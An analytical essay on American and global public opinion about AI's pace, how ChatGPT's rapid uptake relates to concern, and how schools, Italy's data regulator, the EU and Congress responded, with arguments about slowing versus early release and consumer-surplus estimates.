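The share of people who say AI is developing too fast hardly depends on how the question is worded. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The poll reached 2,140 adults and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. Pew's question in February also let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, but 63% still said "too quickly". This suggests that without that option, the unsure would mostly have chosen "about right" or "too slowly".

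More people favor slowing down when asked what companies should do about the pace of AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Together that is 77%, 13 points more than the share who said AI was moving too fast. Two of the four options in this question called for less speed, compared with one of three in the Associated Press poll. Some respondents also avoid the options at either end of a list.

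The same poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the respondents, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned and 11% not at all. Roser adds the first two groups together and reads the total, 73%, as the share who believe that AI might threaten humanity's survival. That reading is probably too strong, because the question itself raises the possibility, and a person who has never thought about it may say "somewhat concerned" to avoid sounding careless. The poll also followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

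The earlier edition, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (30 March 2026), reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured. A slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was about the same in September (53%) as in March (55%).

### What rising use should do to total concern

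Rising use and souring views look contradictory if people who use AI are less worried about it. Total concern is a weighted average:

total concern = (share who use AI × concern among users) + (share who don't × concern among non-users)

Suppose 20% of people use AI, and 40% of users and 60% of non-users are concerned about it. Total concern is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60, or 56%. If use rises to 50% and concern within each group stays the same, the total falls to 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60, or 50%. If the total rises instead, users, non-users or both must have become more concerned.

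Even the fall to 50% requires people to change their minds. If the example were a village of 100, 8 of the 20 users and 48 of the 80 non-users would be concerned, or 56 people in total. If 30 non-users start using AI and it doesn't change their views, 56 villagers are still concerned, no matter which 30 start.

A pollster could nevertheless find a growing gap between users and non-users. If 12 of the 30 newcomers were concerned, 20 of the 50 users are now concerned, which is still 40%. Of the 50 remaining non-users, 36 are concerned, or 72%. The gap has grown from 20 points to 32 because the least worried people started first, although nobody in the village has changed their mind.

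In Pew's figures, ChatGPT use rose by 26 points between 2023 and 2026, while total concern about AI stayed at 52%. If using ChatGPT made people 20 points less likely to be concerned, that rise should have lowered total concern by about five points (26 × 0.20), to 47%. Either using ChatGPT has a much weaker effect than that, or something else added about five points of concern over the same period.

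### Who stays away

The reasons people give for not using chatbots show why simply comparing them with users is misleading. Pew asked adults who don't use chatbots (51% of all adults) how much each of five statements explained why they don't.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concern about use of personal information | 54% | 24% |
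| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Others will judge me | 3% | 11% |

The percentages of non-users citing each major reason add up to 191%, so the average non-user gave nearly two. About half have serious doubts about privacy or accuracy, and those doubts would show up as concern in any poll about AI. For these people, concern came first and kept them from using chatbots. Pew's list of reasons didn't include jobs, the environment or artists' rights, so people who refuse on principle may have ticked "not interested".

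Users mostly think chatbots benefit them. More say chatbots help than hurt their productivity (61% to 9%), how informed they are (58% to 10%) and their creativity (43% to 22%). Slightly more say chatbots hurt their relationships with other people (15%) than help them (13%). Only 36% enjoy using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, so many people find them useful without being fond of them. Finding chatbots useful at work also doesn't determine what someone thinks AI will do to the country.

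Comparing groups of people shows that heavy use can go with either optimism or pessimism:

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect AI to affect them positively | Negatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 20% | 37% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 17% | 28% |
| Upper income | 66% | 34% | 24% |
| Lower income | 41% | 17% | 32% |
| Men | 50% | 29% | 27% |
| Women | 47% | 17% | 33% |
| Asian adults | 70% | 41% | 20% |

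Young adults and people with high incomes use chatbots at the same rate but expect opposite things from AI. Men and women also use them at almost the same rate, but women are much more pessimistic about AI. A young person looking for a first job may have very different prospects from a well-paid manager who uses the same chatbot.

### Studies that test the effect of use

In an experiment, researchers decide who uses AI, so the results don't depend on who chooses to use it. In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) had people use the real ChatGPT in a laboratory, in 20-minute sessions with some guidance. Using it made participants more accepting of AI. The effect was larger for those who explored it with guidance and had no practical task to finish. They also moved closer to what the researchers call solutionism, the belief that technology can solve all of the world's major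 problems.

This is good evidence that a first encounter can change an attitude, but an hour or less in a laboratory is very different from two years of daily use at work. Someone impressed by ChatGPT after 20 minutes hasn't yet found its mistakes in their own field or watched an employer cut jobs. Participants who played with ChatGPT also became more favorable than those who used it as a tool. Most people eventually settle into practical tasks, so the lasting effect of use may be smaller.

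*ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI* describes a study in which the same people were asked twice whether AI in healthcare brings more benefits or more risks. People who had used or tried ChatGPT were less likely to answer "don't know" the second time, and those who had been undecided were more likely to move towards benefits. But overall, attitudes became slightly more cautious.

The decomposition shows that pattern, with use making opinion more favorable and something else making it less favorable by a larger amount. But people chose whether to try ChatGPT, and those who did may already have been moving toward a more favorable view. The researchers accounted for people's initial opinions, which helps, but "don't know" can mean either curiosity or indifference. The study is also about AI in medicine, where people may see clearer benefits than in AI as a whole.

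### Countries and parties

Ipsos' 32-country survey *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found that people in Asia and Latin America tend to be excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America tend to be nervous. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans call AI's present effect on society mixed, but 35% call it negative and only 10% positive. A Pew survey in 37 countries found that pessimism about AI's effects on both jobs and inequality is common, according to *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026).

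Gallup calls a similar contrast the "Paradox of the Worried West". People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). This is consistent with the evidence that using AI makes individuals more favorable. In a hypothetical rich country, 60% of people use AI, and 50% of users and 70% of non-users are worried. In a poorer country, 20% use it, and 20% of users and 40% of non-users are worried. Users are 20 points less worried than non-users in each country, yet total worry is 58% in the rich country and 36% in the poorer one, because both users and non-users are more worried in the rich country. People in a fast-growing economy may expect new technology to improve their lives, while well-paid office workers elsewhere may feel they have more to lose.

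Differences between the parties show even more clearly that something besides use affects opinion. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The gap had closed by 2025, and in June 2026 Democrats were more concerned, at 56% to 49%. But members of both parties use chatbots at nearly the same rate, 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans.

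The split between liberals and conservatives is wider on the most extreme risk, that AI could end humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The figures are now 61% and 44%.

Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose 20 points to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. A likely reason is that Donald Trump, who has opposed slowing AI down, returned to office between the two surveys. Democrats who distrust him may have come to distrust a technology he promotes.

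### AI as an election issue

Polls about concern do not measure salience, which is how much weight people give an issue, compared with others, when they vote. About eight in ten adults told the Associated Press and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they did not have to choose between that and lower taxes or cheaper healthcare.

An issue also needs to favor one party to change who wins. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party would do a good job. If AI alone decided the vote of one person in twenty, and these voters were divided in the same way, the Democrats' lead would grow by 5% of two points, or a tenth of a percentage point. The number of such voters is unknown, and those who care most about AI may lean more to one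 side than the public does. Trump was weak on the issue. A month before the vote, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67% disapproved of his handling of it.

Ortutay and Sanders also noted that data centers, which house the computers that run AI, had become a prominent issue in major races. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. But the news outlet Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

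Local races make it easiest to connect AI with a drawback that voters can see. A family may object to a data center because they worry about noise, water or their electricity bill, even if some of them use ChatGPT every day.

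## How schools, regulators and lawmakers responded

The schools and regulators that restricted ChatGPT in early 2023 were worried about cheating, wrong answers and the handling of personal data, which would have been concerns with a much smaller service too. User numbers had no direct legal effect until August 2026, when the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the EU's strictest rules for online services after its search function had passed 45 million monthly users.

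### New York City's schools

New York City's education department, which runs the largest school system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks in early January 2023, about five weeks after the launch. A spokesperson told Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, that the department did so because of "negative impacts on student learning, and concerns regarding the safety and accuracy of content". Education Week (2023) named cheating as the concern. Neither report gives the number of students using ChatGPT.

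Students could get around the New York City schools' block by using ChatGPT on their own phones or at home, and schools could ask for access, as they could for YouTube and Netflix. School districts in Los Angeles and Baltimore also blocked it, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*.

New York City's schools reversed their restriction on ChatGPT in May. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, the head of the city's schools called the first reaction "knee-jerk fear", though he thought the initial caution was justified (Banks, 2023). He argued that students would work in a world where they needed to understand generative AI, and he pointed out that some teachers were already using it. At one middle school in Queens, students were checking the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, and teachers were trying AI for lesson plans and grading. Use inside the schools therefore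 contributed to the reversal, but Banks gave no figures for that use. He counted more than 1,000 news articles about the restriction since January.

### How fast students took it up

Most students probably had not started using AI for their studies when New York made either decision. The best evidence comes from college students. For *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025 and asked current users when they had first used generative AI for academic work. The study gives the first and last figures in the table, and the others follow from the share of users who started in each semester.

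| Period | Students who had started using AI for academic work |
|---|---|
| Before spring 2023 | 9.4% |
| By the end of spring 2023 | 21% |
| By the end of autumn 2023 | 37% |
| By the end of spring 2024 | 57% |
| By the end of autumn 2024 | 82.7% |

More students started using AI for academic work in autumn 2024 than in any earlier semester, long after the argument over school bans had peaked. The early figures rely on students' memories of up to two years before. They also leave out the 6% of students who had used AI for academic work but had since stopped. Even if all of them had started before spring 2023, the share who started before then would be only about 15%.

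The final figure is more reliable, although only 634 of the college's 2,760 students answered enough questions for the analysis. A separate survey by the student newspaper found that 85.2% used AI in their classes in spring 2025. Many students were light users; in Contractor and Reyes's study, 37% used AI at least a few times a week.

Uptake at Harvard looks faster. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that 87.5% of undergraduates there used generative AI in spring 2024, compared with about 57% at Middlebury at the time. But the Harvard survey asked whether students ever used such products for any purpose, including making images or music. It also kept only 273 responses and overrepresented computer science students.

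Neither college is a good guide to New York's schoolchildren, who were younger and had less freedom to choose their tools. But if their uptake was similar, the city blocked ChatGPT when few students were using it and lifted the restriction when most were still not using it. ChatGPT's abilities were enough to alarm schools, and administrators had a reason to act before they knew how many students would try it.

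Rules may still affect how much students use AI. Students at Middlebury said they would be 39 percentage points less likely to use it if the college prohibited it than if use were unrestricted. The question was hypothetical, and students may overstate how closely they would follow a ban. A ban on using AI for coursework also covers work done at home, which New York's network block did not.

### Italy's restriction and its conditions

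On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy pending an investigation. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in the country.

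The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four findings:

- OpenAI did not properly inform people whose data it collected.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave inaccurate information about people.
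- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13.

A chatbot with a thousand users could have broken all of these rules. The Garante did not cite user numbers in its order but mentioned the many media reports about ChatGPT, as a machine translation in Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* shows. ChatGPT's popularity probably mattered indirectly, because journalists are more likely to report a bug in a famous product, and a regulator with limited staff is more likely to investigate a problem in the news.

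The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for ChatGPT's return, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training and show it to users before they signed up. It had to let people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have errors corrected or deleted. It also had to use consent or "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training instead of its contract with users, let users opt out if it chose legitimate interest, and ask users their age.

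The other two conditions required OpenAI to run an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online by 15 May, and to submit a plan for verifying ages by 31 May. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI told the Garante about its changes, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

### The fine and the court ruling

In its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of the company's worldwide revenue in 2023. In setting the fine, it considered the main violations serious partly because ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly active users in Italy in March 2023, or about 3% of the population. It gave more weight to the fact that OpenAI could have used personal information from the public web for training, which potentially affected everyone in Italy with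 such information online, whether or not they had used ChatGPT.

Another part of the fine was lower because few people were affected. The March bug may have exposed the data of 440 Italian users, and the Garante considered OpenAI's failure to report it a minor violation. It fined the company €320,000 for this, compared with €9 million for the violations concerning training data, transparency and age checks. The remaining €5.68 million was for failing to run the information campaign properly.

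OpenAI argued that it was a research organization that had not planned to run a major consumer service, and that it had quickly improved its practices once ChatGPT had grown enough to fall under the GDPR. The Garante rejected this defense because a company must comply before it starts to process personal data, whether or not its product succeeds.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. It had suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provided a financial guarantee. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in one EU country deals mainly with that country's data protection authority. Ireland's authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened its formal case. The court ruled that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland, even for violations that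 had already ended.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, as PPC Land notes. The ruling therefore removes the penalty but does not clear OpenAI of the Garante's findings. The fine had been the only one in Europe under the GDPR over generative AI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The Garante acted faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in early 2025. In its review of that year, the Garante (2026) mentions that DeepSeek had been downloaded millions of times within days. This fast uptake may have made the case seem more urgent, but the authority again used its powers over personal data, which do not depend on download numbers.

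### What ChatGPT changed in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then prepared amendments. The rules in the original proposal depended mainly on what a system was for. A program that selected job applicants would face strict requirements, but a general model that could write poems or assess job applications had no category of its own. Chatbots would have to tell people that they were talking to a machine.

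| Version | Rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | no separate rules |
| Council draft, November 2021 | general-purpose systems not covered merely because someone could use them for a regulated purpose |
| Council position, December 2022 | adapted high-risk requirements for systems that could have high-risk uses |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | separate duties for "foundation models", with extra duties for generative AI |
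| Final law, 2024 | duties for general-purpose AI models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk" |

ChatGPT cannot have influenced the Council's position. The Council formally adopted it on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, but national ambassadors had approved the text on 18 November. By then, governments had decided to include general-purpose AI in the law, after first leaving it largely outside. They left the details for the Commission to work out later, and allowed developers to avoid the requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions.

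Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted developers of foundation models, which many applications can build on, to assess and reduce risks, examine their training data, document their models and register them in an EU database. Developers of generative AI would also have to disclose that their output was machine-made, design their models to prevent illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used for training. These duties would apply even if nobody used the model for a high-risk purpose.

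ChatGPT very likely contributed to this change, because it made general-purpose models familiar to legislators and voters while Parliament was still writing its position. Other influences included OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and an earlier dispute over copyright and image generators. In April, responding to the open letter that called for a pause in AI development, twelve members of Parliament promised rules for foundation models. They stressed how quickly the technology was advancing rather than how many people used it.

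Without ChatGPT, the AI Act would probably still have included some rules for general-purpose AI, because the Council had already agreed on them. Separate duties for the models would have been less certain. The final law kept these duties, but the main test for the strictest ones is the computing power used to train a model, which is unrelated to its popularity.

### The US Senate hearing

Sam Altman appeared before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, a month before Parliament's vote. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a software imitation of his own voice, which warned of "what happens when technology outpaces regulation". ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing.

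Blumenthal said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. The subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier because the public was not yet aware of the technology. He saw this as a sign of how fast AI was changing, though it also reflected how suddenly the public had discovered LLMs, which researchers had been developing for years.

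Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, doubted that Congress was suited to rapid change. He said the Senate's purpose was to slow things down and take a harder look. That is an argument for a body that can act faster, and Altman proposed one, a government agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Because the requirement would depend on capability rather than number of users, a weak model with a hundred million users might not need a license.

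Altman also told the senators that OpenAI, unlike social networks, did not design ChatGPT to keep people's attention. He said the company was so short of computer chips that it would prefer people to use its products less. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI sells advertising.

The hearing shows that ChatGPT's fame helped bring AI before Congress, but it does not show that user numbers determined what senators wanted to do about AI. The hearing did not lead to a licensing law.

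### The threshold of 45 million users

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, bases some legal duties on user numbers. A platform or search engine with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can face the law's strictest duties. Search engines have to publish their average at least every six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. OpenAI publishes a figure for ChatGPT search, which finds information on the web, but not for ChatGPT as a whole.

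| Six months to | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 times |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 times |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 times |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 times |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 times |

The first two figures come from Search Engine Land, a trade publication, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The September 2025 figure appears in Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, and the March 2026 figure in an analysis by Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

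Passing the threshold did not automatically trigger the strictest duties, because the Commission still had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was. OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million in October 2025, and the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" ten months later, on 31 August 2026. A Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT was like a search engine because it could direct people to websites, and that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

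By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks such as harm to minors, users' mental well-being and elections, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

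The timing depended on who counted as a user. In March 2025, ChatGPT search had 41.3 million monthly users in the EU, just below the threshold of 45 million. ChatGPT as a whole had probably passed 45 million by then, since many conversations do not involve a web search. Counting all of its users would probably have put it over the threshold at least six months earlier.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine find no such separation in the decision, and argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a system related to search.

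### Registered users in the AI Act

The AI Act also refers to user numbers, but gives them less weight. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria in an annex that include the number of registered end users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

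A count of registered users can differ greatly from the monthly average in the DSA. It includes people who signed up once and never returned, but leaves out anyone who uses ChatGPT without an account. A chatbot could lose most of its audience and fall below the DSA's threshold while its number of registered users stayed the same.

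## Arguments drawn from the speed of uptake

People cite ChatGPT's fast spread to argue both for slowing AI development and for releasing new systems early. Others cite it as proof that AI benefits people, or argue that the excitement has drawn attention away from harms AI already causes. The table lists the premises and conclusion of each argument.

| Premise about uptake | Further premise | Conclusion |
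|---|---|---|
| AI spreads faster than schools, courts and legislatures can respond | Harm is hard to undo once people depend on a technology | Developers should slow down |
| Early release lets people use AI while it is still fairly weak | Society learns things from use that laboratory tests miss | Companies should release AI early and in steps |
| Hundreds of millions of people choose to use AI | People choose what benefits them | AI benefits its users |
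| AI already affects many people, while its rapid rise draws attention to what it may become | Attention to future dangers leaves less for present ones | Public debate should focus on present harms |

### Institutions cannot keep up

The best-known call to slow down is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Nearly 32,000 people have signed it. The pause was meant to allow time for shared safety rules and to "give society a chance to adapt".

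The letter's argument is based on the power of the models and an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. It does not mention ChatGPT or how many people used it. Two of the dangers it raises, propaganda and the loss of jobs, depend on how widely people use AI, but a pause in training would not have reduced that use. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) confirms that the pause did not cover systems already on the market, so OpenAI could have complied in full while ChatGPT continued to gain users.

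The United Nations University's *The Great AI Release* says ChatGPT reached its first million users in five days, calls this the fastest adoption of any consumer technology in history, and asks whether companies should have concentrated on scientific uses first. But a million sign-ups is weak evidence of how hard it would have been to change course a month later.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses have built their routines around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Fast uptake makes this worse if people come to depend on a technology faster than they learn about its harms.

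*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presents an economic model of a similar idea, in which society does not know at first how dangerous a technology is but learns over time. The best path of adoption is then "gradual and convex", meaning it starts slowly and speeds up as the technology proves safe. Companies left to themselves adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage from a disaster.

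American adoption has followed the opposite pattern, growing much faster in the first 21 months after ChatGPT's launch than in the next 21. But the model is about adoption by whole sectors of the economy, some much riskier than others, and asking ChatGPT for a birthday poem adds little to the risk of a disaster. Adoption has been slower in medicine, where mistakes do more harm.

Collingridge's dilemma also supports an argument against slowing down. If people learn about a technology's harms mainly by using it, delaying its release postpones the learning along with the harm. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, proposes "experimental governance" instead, in which regulators, companies and the public work together from an early stage and adjust the rules as they learn.

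ChatGPT is also easier to change after wide adoption than a car or a power station, because it runs on OpenAI's own servers and the company can update it for everyone overnight. Italy's data protection authority got OpenAI to add new privacy notices and age questions within a month, when ChatGPT already had more than a million Italian users. Habits are harder to reverse, since changing the software can't give students writing skills they never developed.

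The argument for slowing down therefore requires a measure of dependence on AI, such as the share of work that would stop without it. The closest figure for the United States is the 6.3% of work hours that involved generative AI in mid-2026, and much of that work could presumably continue without it. The evidence from institutions is mixed. The share of American school pupils who said their school had rules on AI rose from 51% in 2025 to 74% in 2026, according to Boston 25 News (2026), but about a quarter still knew of no rules more than three years after ChatGPT's launch.

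### Early release gives society time to adapt

OpenAI agrees that society needs time to adapt, but concludes that it should release AI early. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) says the company wants to release increasingly powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), so that people can experience their benefits and drawbacks and governments can write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), also from OpenAI, adds that no laboratory can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system.

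Experience supports that last claim. OpenAI had expected people to misuse GPT-3 mainly for political disinformation, but it also found them generating spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies, according to an earlier post on the safety of its language models. After ChatGPT's release, the company used replies that people had marked as wrong to make GPT-4 more accurate. It says GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content.

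However, this does not show that OpenAI needed so many users. It learned about the misuse of GPT-3 from a far smaller group of developers. The number of users needed to discover a rare problem is easy to calculate if the problem affects people at random:

chance of missing it = (1 − share of users affected)^(number of users)

The data leak of March 2023 may have exposed 440 of about 1.8 million Italian users, or one in 4,100. A trial with 1,000 users would have had a 78% chance of missing a problem that rare, while a trial with 12,300 would have had only a 5% chance. Beyond that, more users add little to the chance of discovery, but the number of people harmed grows in proportion. At the same rate, a problem among 1.2 billion users would affect about 290,000. The calculation is a rough guide, because software faults don't occur quite at random and some appear only under heavy load. It also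 doesn't apply to harms that take years to develop, such as lost skills, which are easier to detect by running a trial for longer than by adding users.

OpenAI's description of its approach also fits ChatGPT's launch badly. The company says it releases new systems "to a steadily broadening group of people", but it opened ChatGPT to the public on the first day. It had released GPT-2, an earlier model, more gradually, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months in 2019. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* now attributes the company's caution about GPT-2 to its former belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

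Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of using that post to rewrite history. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the post's reasoning favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The principle of learning from release doesn't specify how much evidence of safety a company needs before it releases a model. OpenAI spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety between training and release, so iterative deployment can include a delay for safety work.

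The effect on competitors is a more serious problem. ChatGPT was meant to give society time, but Google and Microsoft both presented rival chatbots within ten weeks of its launch. They would probably have released chatbots eventually, though nobody can say how much later. OpenAI names "accelerating an unsafe race" as a possible reason to change its plans for continuous deployment. If one company's early release makes others hurry, society may get its first warning sooner but have less time before the next, more powerful system.

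Whether a release was gradual depends on how many people gained access at each step, how much more capable each system was than the last, and how long society had before the next. The total number of users does not measure any of these. Recent evidence suggests that steps in access have become larger, since OpenAI can now give most of ChatGPT's users a new ability with one update, as it did with GPT-5's automatic choice of model.

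### Use as evidence of benefit

Economists usually assume that people who choose a product benefit from it. They measure this benefit as consumer surplus, the value of a product to its users beyond what they pay, which can be large even if the product is free. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) estimated in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* that Americans gained $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024.

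Collis gives the calculation in the slides for a talk:

82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months ≈ $97 billion

The major AI companies earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year, so by this estimate users received about 93% of the total gain.

The $98 comes from asking people how much money they would need to give up AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, describe the method. They asked users whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for one month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw only one sum, drawn at random from seven. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

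share who accept p dollars = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β ln p)))

Here α and β are the values that best fit the answers. The median value, e^(−α/β), is the sum that half of users would accept. The average value is the area under the curve showing the share of users who refuse each offer, from zero to the highest offer of $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
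| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The 2024 estimate of $97 billion is probably too high. It uses the same $98 as the July 2025 survey, so it seems to combine 2025 values with the number of users in 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ran a small survey in December 2024, in which the median was only 52 cents.

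A minority of users account for most of the surplus. In March 2026, 12% turned down $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. If every user valued AI as little as the median user did, the annual total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. In the data Collis presented, 44% of users said they would give up AI for a month for one dollar. So AI can be widely used while benefiting some people greatly and many others hardly at all.

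The answers were also hypothetical, since nobody had to give anything up. People may accept a dollar without thinking about next month's deadlines, or refuse $500 that they would take if offered actual cash. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the true total could be higher, because they cap each person's value at $500 and because losing AI for a whole year may be worse for people than losing it for twelve separate months.

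Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, based on the latest survey. The average value per user fell slightly after March, so the increase since then came from new users. From July 2025 to March 2026, higher value per user alone added about $31 billion, and new users alone added about $19 billion. The other $5 billion came from the two changes together, because the new users also had the higher values.

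### Products that people would prefer not to exist

A person can value a product and still wish that nobody had it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first if everyone else kept using it and then if other participants at their university were also asked to stop. They also asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants to stop together. Some students later received real offers based on their answers, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

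| What the platform is worth for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To users, if others keep using it | $55 | $47 |
| To users, if some others stop | $39 | $37 |
| To users, compared with everyone stopping | −$24 | −$6 |
| To users and non-users, compared with everyone stopping | −$43 | −$9 |

The average TikTok user wanted to be paid $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. Many students who wanted the platforms gone kept using them because they were afraid of missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. They found no sign of one for Maps, an app without a social side. Only 5% of respondents would have preferred that Maps not exist.

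The surveys of AI's value correspond only to the first row of the table, because they ask what a person would lose by giving up AI while others keep using it. TikTok also looks beneficial by that measure.

For many uses, a chatbot is probably more like Maps, since someone who asks how to fix a tap doesn't care whether the neighbors ask too. Competition can make it more like TikTok. Suppose two students are graded against each other, and each could get a better grade by using AI but would learn less. If both use it, neither gains an advantage and both learn less, yet each would still want to be paid to be the only one to stop.

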